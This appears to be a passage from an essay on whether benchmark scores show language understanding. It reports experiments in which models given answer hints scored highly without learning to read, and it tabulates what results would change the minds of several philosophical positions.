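| A sentence stating the correct answer added to the passage | 42.1 to 44.9 |
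| The same, with a note at the start saying where to find the answer | 42.0 to 45.1 |
| Whole passage replaced by the correct answer | 49.5 to 66.0 |
| All three wrong options ruled out in the question | 27.8 to 37.2 |

Telling the models the answer hardly helped, and telling them which options were wrong made them do worse. The models may have matched the words in the question to the options and ignored the word "not".

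The researchers then trained new copies on passages that contained both the note and the answer. These models scored between 95.1 and 98.9 percent on new items of the same kind, but only 27 to 29 percent on the ordinary questions, where guessing would earn 25 percent. They had learned to find the hint but almost nothing about reading the rest of the passage. A model could therefore score nearly 99 percent with almost no ability at the task the exam was written to test.

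The five models are much older and weaker than current ones, and a model trained without hints may not use one as a hint. But the idea is still useful because it could reveal a failure unrelated to difficulty.

A test with a true hint works best alongside one with a misleading hint. A system that accepts whatever is added to a text will do very well when the hint is true and very badly when it is false, while a system that ignores additions will score the same either way. A good reader should benefit from the true hint and reject the false one when the passage contradicts it. Jev often accepts flawed arguments for wrong answers, so an improvement with true hints would not by itself show that it had weighed the hints.

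The test must also leave room for the system's score to rise. Parikh and colleagues avoided datasets on which models already did nearly as well as people. A system that gets 990 of 1,000 items right can gain at most ten more, so researchers would learn more by simplifying adversarial items that it had failed.

### What would change people's minds

None of these writers names a score that would settle the matter. The table lists results that should count against each position, based on the arguments for it.

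| Position | Result that should change its holder's mind | Could a test score be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding is a set of abilities (Dietterich) | The system falls far below people on new or altered items that require the same ability | Yes |
| Success counts only if tricks cannot produce it (Levesque) | The system matches people on new sentence pairs with invented words | Yes, if people agree on the test beforehand |
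| A failure may hide an ability (Firestone) | The gap remains when people and the system get comparable items, options and instructions | Yes |
| Humanlike understanding requires concepts (Mitchell and Krakauer) | The system has compact models of cause and effect and uses them on unfamiliar problems | Only in part |
| Intelligence depends on the internal process (Block) | An examination shows how the system produces its answers | No |
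| Text alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | None, if meaning is by definition a link to something outside language | No |

Someone who agrees with Dietterich can judge each result separately. If people still got about 98 percent of the edited film reviews right, Jev's 26 percent would be strong evidence that it lacks part of the ability to read reviews, but little evidence about whether it can sort messages to a bank. If people also did badly, the problem would more likely be the edits.

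Levesque's position depends more on the details of the test than on the score. Suppose researchers wrote 200 new pairs with invented words, and people got both sentences right in 90 percent of them. A system that ignored the changed word would get no pair entirely right, and one that guessed would get about a quarter. Neither method would easily explain a system that reached 90 percent. Someone who then called the test flawed would need to explain what trick the system had used, as researchers did for the sentence about the tree and the roof.

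Mitchell and Krakauer are harder to classify. They suggest that any test for very large models may contain correlations, too subtle for people to notice, that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Someone who assumed this of every test would give P(R | not U) about the same value as P(R | U), so no score could change the odds. But the two also ask whether such correlations should still be called "spurious" if they gave a system abilities equivalent to human understanding, and they are open to calling the result a new form of understanding. They want new tests and methods that reveal how a system reaches its answers.

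Only evidence about a particular system's internal process could change Block's mind about it. A high score on new items would rule out a stored list but not other unintelligent processes. Under Bender and Koller's definition, even examining the process is irrelevant if the system has learned only from text. It would matter whether the system had also learned from something outside language, such as images or physical experience, and a person could check that in the training records without testing the system.
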